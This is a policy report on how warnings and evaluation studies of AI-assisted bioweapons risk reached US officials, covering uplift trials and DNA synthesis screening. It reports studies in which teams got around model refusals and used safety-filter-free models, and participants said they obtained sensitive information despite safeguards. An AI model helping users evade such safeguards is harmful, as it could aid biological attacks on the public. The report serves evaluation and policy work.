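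Casagrande's team had put several dozen questions to leading models, each at least ten times because a model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time. The team then put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that he had happened to look at an unusual moment, because a year earlier he would probably have judged the risk low, and a year later models that could truly help an attacker might already be available.

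He also acknowledged uncertainty, telling the senators that a small trial with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had given mixed and preliminary results (the next section covers studies of this kind). He did not want anyone to think only about pandemics. Gryphon had held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who listed other kinds of misuse, including attempts to damage ecosystems or the biotechnology industry.

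The forums did not lead directly to a law. Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024 that left legislation to the Senate's committees.

By the time of Casagrande's forum, President Biden had already acted. His Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, had several provisions on biology:

- **Reporting.** Companies developing the largest models had to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests, including tests for biological misuse. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the reporting threshold was 10²³ computing operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.
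- **Study.** Federal agencies had to examine how AI might help people develop biological weapons.
- **Synthesis screening.** The order led to a framework, published in April 2024, under which researchers with federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders.

Two days after the order, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). The order and the speech are the clearest signs that the warnings of 2023 reached the top of government. Nobody can say how much each warning contributed. Scientists had been discussing synthesis screening long before chatbots, so AI may have given officials a reason to adopt an existing idea.

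President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, about three months before the purchasing rule was due to take effect. His May 2025 order on biological research gave OSTP, the White House science office, 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. The new version would also have covered privately funded researchers, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Among the suggestions specialists sent in, EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), from a consortium of engineering biologists, recommended regular updates to the screening standards. The deadline passed without a new framework, and in early 2026 no federal rule required anyone in the United States to screen DNA orders.

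### The open letter of June 2026

The next large appeal was for much less. On June 3, 2026, two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), published a letter calling on Congress to make synthesis screening mandatory before the session ended. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) prints the full text. The requirement would cover companies that make DNA synthesis machines as well as those that sell DNA and RNA. The letter also called for sellers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got past screening.

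The letter's claims about AI are modest. It notes that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in their own specialities, but it calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". It says there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have stopped attackers will erode, and that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

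This probably helps explain who signed. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, security specialists from both parties and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Christine Wormuth, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed because she considered screening practical and effective. Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) also names as signatories the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

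Some signatories had interests at stake. The AI companies were asking Congress to regulate a different industry, which would burden them little. Two of the DNA makers whose executives signed, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, belong to an industry body that has promoted voluntary screening since 2009, as Quartz (2026) noted, so a legal requirement would mostly burden competitors that do not screen. These interests do not make the proposal a bad one, but the AI chief executives' support for it is little evidence of whether they would accept rules on their own products.

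The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, the bill most closely associated with the letter, predates it. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill early in 2026, and the letter applauded "the legislative efforts currently underway". The bill would require sellers to screen customers and orders and to keep records, according to *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026). It was still a proposal in mid-June. California was considering a similar bill. The letter does not mention audits or penalties, and one signatory argued in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a rule without them would amount to voluntary guidance.

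### Senator Ossoff's letter

The clearest documented effect of the open letter came three weeks later, on June 24, when Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who had attended the 2023 hearing, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP. Ossoff quoted the open letter in his second paragraph, noted that more than 400 days had passed since the president asked for a new screening framework, and requested written answers by July 17 (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026).

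Ossoff asked some very good questions. He asked whether the framework was finished and, if not, when it would be. He also asked what further legal authority OSTP needed from Congress, and which departments were best placed to oversee DNA sales. Experts often leave these matters out. But he also asked whether AI in biology "should be regulated to prevent harm", a question so broad that Kratsios could have answered it without committing to anything.

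The letter also shows that details can get lost between experts and a senator's office. Ossoff quoted the sentence about eroding knowledge barriers but not the remark just before it that the evidence was mixed. He also wrote that AI "is now capable of developing synthetic nucleic acid". AI systems can design sequences, but a company or laboratory still has to make the physical DNA, which is why screening DNA orders might work. The error did not affect his questions, but it could matter in the definitions section of a bill.

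There is no public sign of a reply. OSTP approved its policy on high-risk research three days after Ossoff's deadline, but that policy was overdue before he wrote and is separate from the screening framework.

### Warnings in the autumn of 2026

In early September the *Financial Times* reported that technology firms were hurrying to reduce the threat of AI-assisted bioterrorism. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, summarised the report, in which one safety expert warned of a "'Mythos' moment" for biology. Mythos is the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed security specialists that spring.

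On September 23 Amodei addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting convened by France. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called AI the top global security issue and proposed a ban on AI bioweapons. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he also asked countries to work out how to verify what models can do and to agree on common standards for testing them. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits biological weapons, however they are made, but it has no inspectorate. Verification would add more than another ban, but governments would find it much harder to agree on.

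Governments responded differently. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the companies were right and that Britain would put AI safety standards at the centre of its G20 presidency the following year. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, which can veto any Council resolution, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". He objected to the remedy, so a better explanation of the danger would not have addressed his objection.

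### One scenario and interested messengers

Vivid warnings about AI and biological weapons have usually featured a lone amateur with a chatbot. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes two specialists, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the field is "overly focused" on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They think this focus leaves states and organised terrorist groups under-examined, and that preparing for a pandemic virus is a poor guide to preparing for other threats, such as chemical weapons or agents that do not spread between people. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that attackers of middling ability are the greater danger. He also says that the risk from AI in biology is no longer theoretical.

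It is hard to judge how fixated officials have become on amateur attackers. Most of the 2023 order's biological provisions would have helped against several kinds of attacker, and at the hearing Blumenthal imagined a threat from an AI with no human attacker. The more general problem may be that speakers cannot control which frightening image an audience will remember.

Self-interest is a separate difficulty. Anthropic commissioned the 2023 study, kept the details secret and sent its chief executive to present the conclusions. The secrecy was reasonable because the details were an information hazard, but it left senators with little to check in public. Semafor noted that people repeatedly cited the biological danger as a reason for caution about open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic sells access to models that others cannot download, so such caution could help it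 commercially. However, Amodei also asked for mandatory tests that he said might substantially slow AI development, including his own company's. Hawley's questions about Google's investment were fair, but to find out whether the study was sound, he would have needed to ask someone who had seen the results and had no stake in them.

Outside specialists did not all agree with the companies. Semafor's reporter found that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned the objections of people who study such weapons. One of them, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union. She argued that every stage of the work needs different, highly trained people whose hands-on skill a chatbot cannot replace. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, took a position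 between hers and Amodei's. He told The Cipher Brief in late 2024 that AI did not yet appear able to design the things he feared most, but that governments should set up tests and rules anyway. His advice is harder to dismiss as marketing because he does not run an AI company.

### Hyperbole, apathy and waiting for proof

Lentzos and her colleagues, whose article the US State Department sponsored, object to both exaggeration and complacency. They argue that much, if not all, of what chatbots offer was already available to anyone good at searching the internet. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so a weapons maker needs long trial and error, and skill is a bigger obstacle than materials. If biological weapons were easy to make, they reason, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. Exaggeration therefore draws money and senior officials' time towards one narrow threat. They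 want structured assessments of AI by governments, independent experts or a scientific advisory body under the Biological Weapons Convention.

The historical argument is strong, but it describes a time before AI could help would-be attackers. The comparison with internet searches is now less convincing. By the spring of 2025, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Transformer. That result does not show that the model can guide a beginner through real laboratory work.

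*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, concluded that Congress would have been wrong to regulate in response to the first warnings. Some experts had called for a ban on open-source language models in 2023, but by early 2024 RAND had found that current models did not increase the risk.

The reply is that reassurance can go out of date just as quickly. In December 2024 a review by researchers from several universities and companies, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, found that the systems then available posed no immediate risk. *How to solve AI biosecurity* points out that by April 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were approaching its "high risk" level. That warning was partly a precaution and does not prove the review wrong about the models it covered. But passing a law can take years, and Casagrande's comparison of older and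 newer models suggests that a finding about this year's systems may be a poor guide to next year's.

Amodei's forecast shows how hard it is to judge whether a warning was right. The two to three years it covered ended in July 2026. Models had become far better at biology by then, yet the letter he signed that June still described the evidence on present threats as mixed. The written forecast also applied only if nobody added safeguards, and companies had added some, so the absence of an attack does not refute it. An official could ask for a forecast that is easier to check, such as one that names a test, a score and a date.

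Officials can also look for measures worth taking whoever is right. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University agreed, and thought closing basic gaps in biosecurity would achieve the most for the money. Synthesis screening is one of those gaps, and people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy have signed a letter about it.

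## How studies of AI's help to novices were read by policymakers

Much of the evidence behind these arguments comes from uplift studies. Researchers give one group an AI system and the internet, give another only the internet, and compare how well they do. Two such studies came out in January 2024, and within months policy papers cited them as evidence that chatbots added no biological risk.

### Two studies in January 2024

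*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, tested language models from the summer of 2023. Teams of three played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name.

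Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological and operational scores by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that a plan strong on one and very weak on the other would score low. The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the teams without it 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which began at 7.

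One of the models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. RAND therefore added a team skilled at getting around such refusals, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. But only four experts scored that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores, so the comparison is not quite fair. The researchers attributed the plan's biological strengths to careful reading of published papers. Two other added teams, whose members knew little about biology or language models, did badly even with AI. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered more than whether it had AI.

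OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that individually tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use the company's GPT-4 model. Everyone had up to five hours for five research tasks written by Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific. The graders did not know who had used the model. On a ten-point scale, the model raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students.

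The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version. It is therefore unclear whether the experts gained more because of their knowledge or because their version lacked safeguards.

OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but this depended on how the researchers handled multiple comparisons. The trial had five measures, five tasks and two groups, and with that many comparisons, a few will probably look significant by chance. The researchers therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold the more comparisons there are. They added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only that measure, without the correction. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, identified this as critics'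 main objection.

The correction is a standard protection against false alarms. But OpenAI pointed out that for a warning system, missing a danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm. How to balance those two errors is partly a policy question, and the officials who received the result had no say in it.

### What twelve teams can and cannot rule out

RAND published the scores of its 12 main teams, so it is possible to work out roughly how much the exercise could have missed.

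| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

1. The eight teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than the four without it.
2. Scores varied a lot from team to team, from 1.98 to 5.11 among those with AI. With so few teams, that variation gives the difference a standard error of about 0.46 points. This is roughly how far the result would typically move if RAND repeated the exercise with new teams.
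3. A 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors either side of the result when there are this few teams. It therefore runs from about −1.2 to +0.8.

The scores are thus compatible with AI making plans more than a point worse, making no difference, or making them up to 0.8 points better. They are strong evidence against a very large effect, such as these models lifting the average plan from 3.5 to a satisfactory 7. If the models had truly improved plans by one point, an exercise of this size would have had only about a 50% chance of finding a significant difference. The true gain would have had to be about 1.4 points for that chance to reach 80%.

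This calculation is rough because it ignores differences between the scenarios. It also doesn't cover newer models, models without safeguards, or laboratory work, which RAND did not test. Nobody knows how much half a point on the scale would change the likelihood of a real attack.

The low scores are arguably more reassuring than the comparison, because no team, with or without AI, wrote a plan that the experts thought would work. But this result depends on who took part, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their participants might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers.

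### From "no significant difference" to "no risk"

The wording became stronger in stages, starting at RAND. Mouton and colleagues reported no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without AI help, and said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. But they also wrote that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier", which a null result from 12 teams cannot establish. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter item for policy readers, then stated that the results suggested current models "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a non-state group, though it added that research should continue as the technology changed.

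The same month, staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had set up, published a short paper for policymakers, *Risks of AIxBio* (2024). It cited RAND's study to support its statement that language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". RAND had tested planning and warned that carrying out a plan would probably be harder still.

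Later readers treated the staff paper as separate confirmation of RAND's finding. ITIF quoted it in April 2024 as the commission's own assessment, although the paper states that it does not necessarily represent the commission's position. In December, the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cited RAND's exercise and noted that the commission had reached the same conclusion. A reader could easily have counted RAND, the commission and the review as three independent sources, but all of them relied partly on the same 15 teams.

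OpenAI's result was also reported without its qualifications. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (August 2024) reported that experts from OpenAI and RAND, among others, said the language models of the time did not increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. But OpenAI's paper from that January had stated that GPT-4 without safeguards "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats".

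The reassurance was probably a fair guess about the chatbots of 2023, but officials took it as a measurement, often without being told how old the models were. The models RAND tested were already most of a year old when ITIF used the result to argue against early regulation.

### The AI systems that a study leaves out

The NSCEB staff paper also had a useful table that sorted the risks by kind of AI and the user's skill. Amateurs with language models might wrongly believe they knew enough to make a weapon. Amateurs were unlikely to be able to use biological design tools at all. Experts with design tools were the main worry, because they might design more harmful pathogens or get past synthesis screening. The paper listed no current concerns about experts with language models. That same month, OpenAI found its largest gains among experts, though those gains were uncertain.

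RAND and OpenAI had studied only language models. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examined design tools. It was published by the National Academies, which convene committees of scientists to advise the US government. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had called for the study, and the Department of Defense requested it.

According to the National Academies, the committee was to consider biological design tools and the biological data used to train AI, focusing on threats that spread from host to host and could cause epidemics or pandemics. It was therefore not asked whether a chatbot could help a beginner, the question that had alarmed senators in 2023. Poisons and agents that do not spread between people were also outside its focus.

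These limits are defensible, because a committee can answer a narrow question thoroughly and pandemics are the worst case. Officials themselves set most of the limits when they commissioned the study. But an official who saw only the report's title, or the press release's headline, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), could easily think the report was about AI in general.

Dividing the subject by type of AI has also become harder. In 2024 the NSCEB staff knew of one company with a chatbot that could operate design tools, and they thought that such a system helping amateurs produce risky designs was "still far from a reality". Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude had designed protein binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026)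 note in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that laboratory tests confirmed the designs. A study of chatbots' answers would miss this ability, and a study confined to specialised tools might too. Axios also reported that a RAND team has been exploring whether AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, reduce the expertise needed to make a weapon.

### Test scores and stricter safeguards in 2025

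In the spring of 2025, officials began to hear a very different message, based on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers must pick out all the true ones. The virologists who set the human benchmark had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or help from colleagues.

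The leading model scored 43.8% on a test of practical knowledge, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%, according to Chan and colleagues. The often-quoted 94% is the share of experts the model beat. People can easily misremember it as the model's score, but the model got more than half the questions wrong. Still, the 2023 models had given little reason to expect that a model would beat most specialists on such a hard test so soon.

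Experts wrote the questions in technical language, though, and a beginner may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. People easily overlook this limit. Even the cautious open letter of June 2026 led to a news report headlined "Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make". Researchers have overlooked it too. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the organisers of the 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that language models would put pandemic agents within reach of many people, including some who had hardly ever worked in a laboratory.

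It is no longer unusual for an AI model to beat virologists at this test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model scored 52% on the text-only questions, against 21.1% for experts. That tied it for third place among 13 models, so at least four models had more than doubled the experts' score, and an official now learns little from hearing that a new model has done the same.

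In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that one reason was the company's own trials, in which novices with AI did notably better at tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. They add that earlier uplift studies had sometimes included as few as eight to ten people. Anthropic thus acted on the kind of small trial that had been reassuring when RAND ran one. Both responses can be reasonable, because a company needs less evidence to take a precaution than a scientist needs to claim a discovery. Officials should know whether they are looking at a precaution or a scientific finding.

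In December 2025 RAND published its own warning, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety tests put too much weight on tacit knowledge. They questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate. They also pointed to a Norwegian extremist who had managed complicated chemistry to build a bomb. They concluded from this that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

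The dialogues are good evidence about the quality of the advice but weaker evidence about whether a novice could follow it, and making explosives is an imperfect guide to working with living cells. Different authors had tested newer models in a different way, but an official who remembers only the name on the cover might think that RAND had changed its mind about the same question. ITIF had already described the January 2024 study as a reversal of RAND's earlier tone, so the later work would have looked like a second reversal in two years.

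### Two trials published in February 2026

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

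However, the models often did better alone than with a novice using them. This suggests the trial mainly measured the quality of the models' own answers and how often novices made them worse. Ten of the 57 participants did all the written and multiple-choice tests, and everyone knew which group they were in.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of AI's help to novices in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

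Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists had expected 27% and experienced forecasters 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The trial's results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish as other participants to 2.6 times as likely. The forecasters' estimate of 2.25 times falls within that range. They were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish, but the trial does not rule out their estimate of how much AI would help.

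Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though this result was also consistent with no benefit. But the models often suggested wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

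A speaker could truthfully tell a committee that AI made novices four times more accurate, or that it failed to help them finish laboratory work. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, and they warn against comparing figures from such different studies. The gap between digital and laboratory tasks may also narrow. Chan and colleagues describe tests in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Hong and colleagues did not let novices use such automation, and they caution against treating their results as a worst case.

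### Whether the evidence justifies action

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and his co-authors, makes the fullest case that the evidence is weak. Getting information is one early step in a chain, and an attacker must also get materials, make the agent and release it. As of late 2024, they knew of no study linking AI's help with information to success at the later steps. They also noted that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in most of the studies comparing AI with the internet. They wanted research on the whole chain and on specialised biological models, and did not want governments to require tests of doubtful validity. Some of them worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in avoiding such requirements, while others were at universities and research institutes.

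Their criticism was sound, and the 2026 trials addressed part of it. Hong and colleagues found that laboratory work remained a serious obstacle, which supported the critics. The claim that AI adds little to what the internet offers has held up less well, at least for computer-based work.

Biosecurity specialists were divided from the start. For *Anonymous answers*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed experts who included government policymakers and research funders. One called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat but worried about design tools. Another expected chatbots to soon give attackers information they would not have known to ask for. A third had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a bioterrorist. Several with different views on chatbots said that DNA orders need better screening. The interviews were published about a year after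 they took place, so some of the experts may have changed their minds. Their disagreement still shows that one specialist's view may not represent the field's.

Those who want action do not generally claim that a novice can already make a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) said that advancing AI was "likely to lower barriers" for people who want to cause harm. In a briefing for policymakers, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) argued that the government had to act because it had never said which biological risks companies should test for. The center wanted narrow rules aimed at pathogens that could cause mass casualties worldwide.

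ITIF and the Center for Health Security disagree less about the data than about who should carry the burden of proof. ITIF thinks regulators should wait for evidence of harm and meanwhile strengthen general biosecurity rules. The Center for Health Security thinks the possible harm is too great to wait. The amount of evidence required should depend on the measure. Weak evidence is enough to justify telling companies what to test for, which costs little and would produce better evidence. A ban on open-source language models, which some experts proposed in 2023, would have needed much stronger evidence than anyone had then.

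### Questions to ask about an uplift study

An official can ask these questions without knowing statistics, and a good researcher should be able to answer each in a minute or two.

1. *What did the participants produce?* They may have answered questions, written a plan or done laboratory work. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another.
2. *Which models did they use, and were the safeguards on?* The official should also ask what developers have released since, because results often reach governments after the models are out of date.
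3. *How big an effect could the study have missed?* The researchers should give a range. Without one, "no significant difference" can mean that AI does not help or that the study was too small to tell.
4. *What did you predict beforehand?* Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, so nobody could choose a more striking one later.
5. *How well did the best participants do?* An average can hide one very capable person or team, and an attack may need only one.
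6. *Which people, AI systems and threats did you leave out, and who decided that?* If the government wrote the terms of reference, it may have to commission another study to fill the gap.
7. *Who paid, who supplied the models and who could stop publication?* Walsh points out that company funding creates an apparent conflict of interest, while outsiders may not get access to unreleased models. In the laboratory trial, two funders, one of them an AI industry body, each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication.
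8. *What result would have led you to give the opposite advice?* If the researcher cannot think of one, the advice probably does not depend on the study.

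## A think-tank roundtable for AI experts, biologists and congressional staff

On June 12, 2025, more than 50 people from universities, companies and government met in Washington to discuss how AI might change the risk of biological attacks and accidents. They included people from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, and from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, hosted the meeting.

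Its partner, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), paid for the event. FLI is a non-profit best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI. It had given FAS $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and global risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). The biology roundtable was one of six, and others dealt with nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, military uses of AI and artificial general intelligence.

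The Federation of American Scientists' account, published in January 2026, does not name the people whose views it reports. It attributes views to "participants", "several attendees" or "one participant", and notes that those present did not necessarily endorse the policy options. This probably makes it easier for an aide to admit confusion or for a company's employee to disagree with the company. But the account is about communities that misunderstand each other, and readers cannot tell whether the biologists disagreed with the AI researchers, or whether "several" people were officials or colleagues from one institute.

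More than 300 people attended the project's workshops. The project's final report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), lists the 64 who agreed to be named. None of them is listed with a congressional office or a company that develops frontier models, but the list includes the head of those companies' industry body.

### The pre-reading and its competing stories

FAS gave participants three papers to read beforehand. Hamza Chaudhry of FLI wrote about how to frame the risks, and Oliver Stephenson of FAS about ways to reduce them. Yong-Bee Lim, also of FAS, wrote about how experts disagree.

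Lim reported no agreement on which risks are most likely or which should take priority. Some specialists think biological weapons are inevitable, others think the barriers remain high, and others combine the two views. The meaning of "biosecurity" has also been changing. It used to mean limiting access to dangerous materials, equipment, knowledge and facilities to authorised people, but some countries now merge it with public health. An official who agrees to spend more on biosecurity could therefore be thinking of either access controls or public health.

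Lim also described the stories that governments and the public tell about each technology. He took the four AI stories from a 2021 analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The last column of the table illustrates how each story might affect an official's reaction to the same proposal.

| Story | What it says | How a proposal to restrict an AI biology tool might sound |
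|---|---|---|
| AI: competition | Countries are racing for a decisive advantage | A gift to China |
| AI: killer robots | Weapons will fight without human supervision | A matter for the military |
| AI: a world without work | Machines will replace workers | Beside the point |
| AI: economic gold rush | AI will create enormous wealth | A brake on growth |
| Biology: compounding dangers | Risky experiments and COVID-19 show that science needs watching | Overdue |
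| Biology: green technology | Living cells can replace dirty chemical processes | An obstacle to cleaner industry |
| Biology: economic engine | Biotechnology will strengthen medicine, farming and defence | A burden on a strategic industry |

None of the four AI stories is about biology, so an expert who wants to discuss AI-assisted pathogens has to turn the official's attention away from whichever story they already have in mind. Lim remarked that Skynet, the rogue system in the *Terminator* films, comes up in every meeting on AI.

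### Old evidence and scattered responsibility

One participant described a three-year lag between the AI models of 2022 and the policy of 2025. The lag builds up because researchers have to design a study, recruit people, analyse the results and publish them, and then officials have to hear about them. Developers keep releasing new models in the meantime.

The pre-reading had the same problem. Chaudhry told participants that "today's LLMs" (large language models) had not significantly improved plans for biological attacks, citing RAND's exercise, whose models were almost two years old by then. He added that the situation was changing. FAS then took seven months to publish its account, and two new trials of how much AI helps novices appeared the following month.

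Participants wanted tests that keep pace with new models and resemble real use, in which people combine several models and tools. FAS therefore proposed a standing government programme of rapid testing, and funding for cheaper benchmarks and real-world studies. But quick studies are usually small, and small studies can rule out little, as RAND's 12-team study showed. Officials would probably need quick tests to spot changes and slower trials to find out what the changes mean.

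Stephenson identified a shortage of people as another obstacle. AI and biology move so fast that few specialists can keep up with both, so few can explain one field to people in the other or check what an official has heard. Participants also said that responsibility was scattered among agencies, jurisdictions and companies, and that the subject lacked champions. FAS suggested that the executive branch consolidate these responsibilities, but did not say which department should lead.

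The roundtable report warns about alarms that officials cannot rely on. BioWatch, a federal programme meant to detect biological attacks on American cities, often flagged naturally occurring microbes as weapons. The false alarms undermined trust in the system and made it harder to respond quickly.

### Two channels for results

Several participants proposed what the report calls "bifurcated pathways" for sharing results. Researchers would publish their general findings so that the public could see what governments were relying on, and give sensitive details only to selected people through protected channels. For an uplift study, the public version might include the number of participants, the models used and the size of the effect. The protected version might add which steps the AI helped with and how users got past its safeguards.

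In the bird flu dispute, the government had no second channel, and so no workable way to share the methods that the biosecurity board wanted withheld. The private briefing that Amodei offered senators in 2023 was a protected channel of sorts, but his company controlled it.

The roundtable report does not specify who would run the channels or decide who gets access. Without a check on these decisions, a company could keep an embarrassing result out of the public version by calling it dangerous. An independent reviewer could guard against this by reading both versions and certifying that the public one is a fair summary. *Converging Risks* develops part of the idea, recommending a shared vocabulary for AI incidents and both classified and unclassified channels between governments. It leaves open who should validate test results and how to protect the sensitive ones.

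### The 2026 reports and "translation infrastructure"

The project ended in May 2026 with the roughly 70-page *Converging Risks* and an eight-page briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*. By then FAS had also given six briefings to policymakers and "key offices", which it does not name in its project summary.

The final report sorts opinion about AI into three camps. People in the "mirage" camp think AI is overhyped and compare it to cryptocurrencies. The "normal technology" camp expects it to spread over decades, as electricity did. The "autonomous power" camp thinks AI systems may come to act for themselves and escape human control, and draws comparisons with evolution or pandemics.

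According to *Converging Risks*, the camps often talk past each other because one person is thinking of test scores, another of a failed government purchase, and a third of a system that does not exist yet. They also use "safety" to mean three things: preventing accidents, stopping human attackers and controlling the AI itself. Amodei and Senator Blumenthal talked past each other in this way at the 2023 hearing.

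FAS's main answer is for government to build "capacity, coordination, and translation infrastructure", without which it thinks its other recommendations cannot work. This would have five parts:

- **Testing.** A better-funded federal centre would test AI systems independently and develop standards.
- **People.** Agencies would hire permanent technical staff and could call on a reserve of outside experts, with security clearances already in place, during a crisis.
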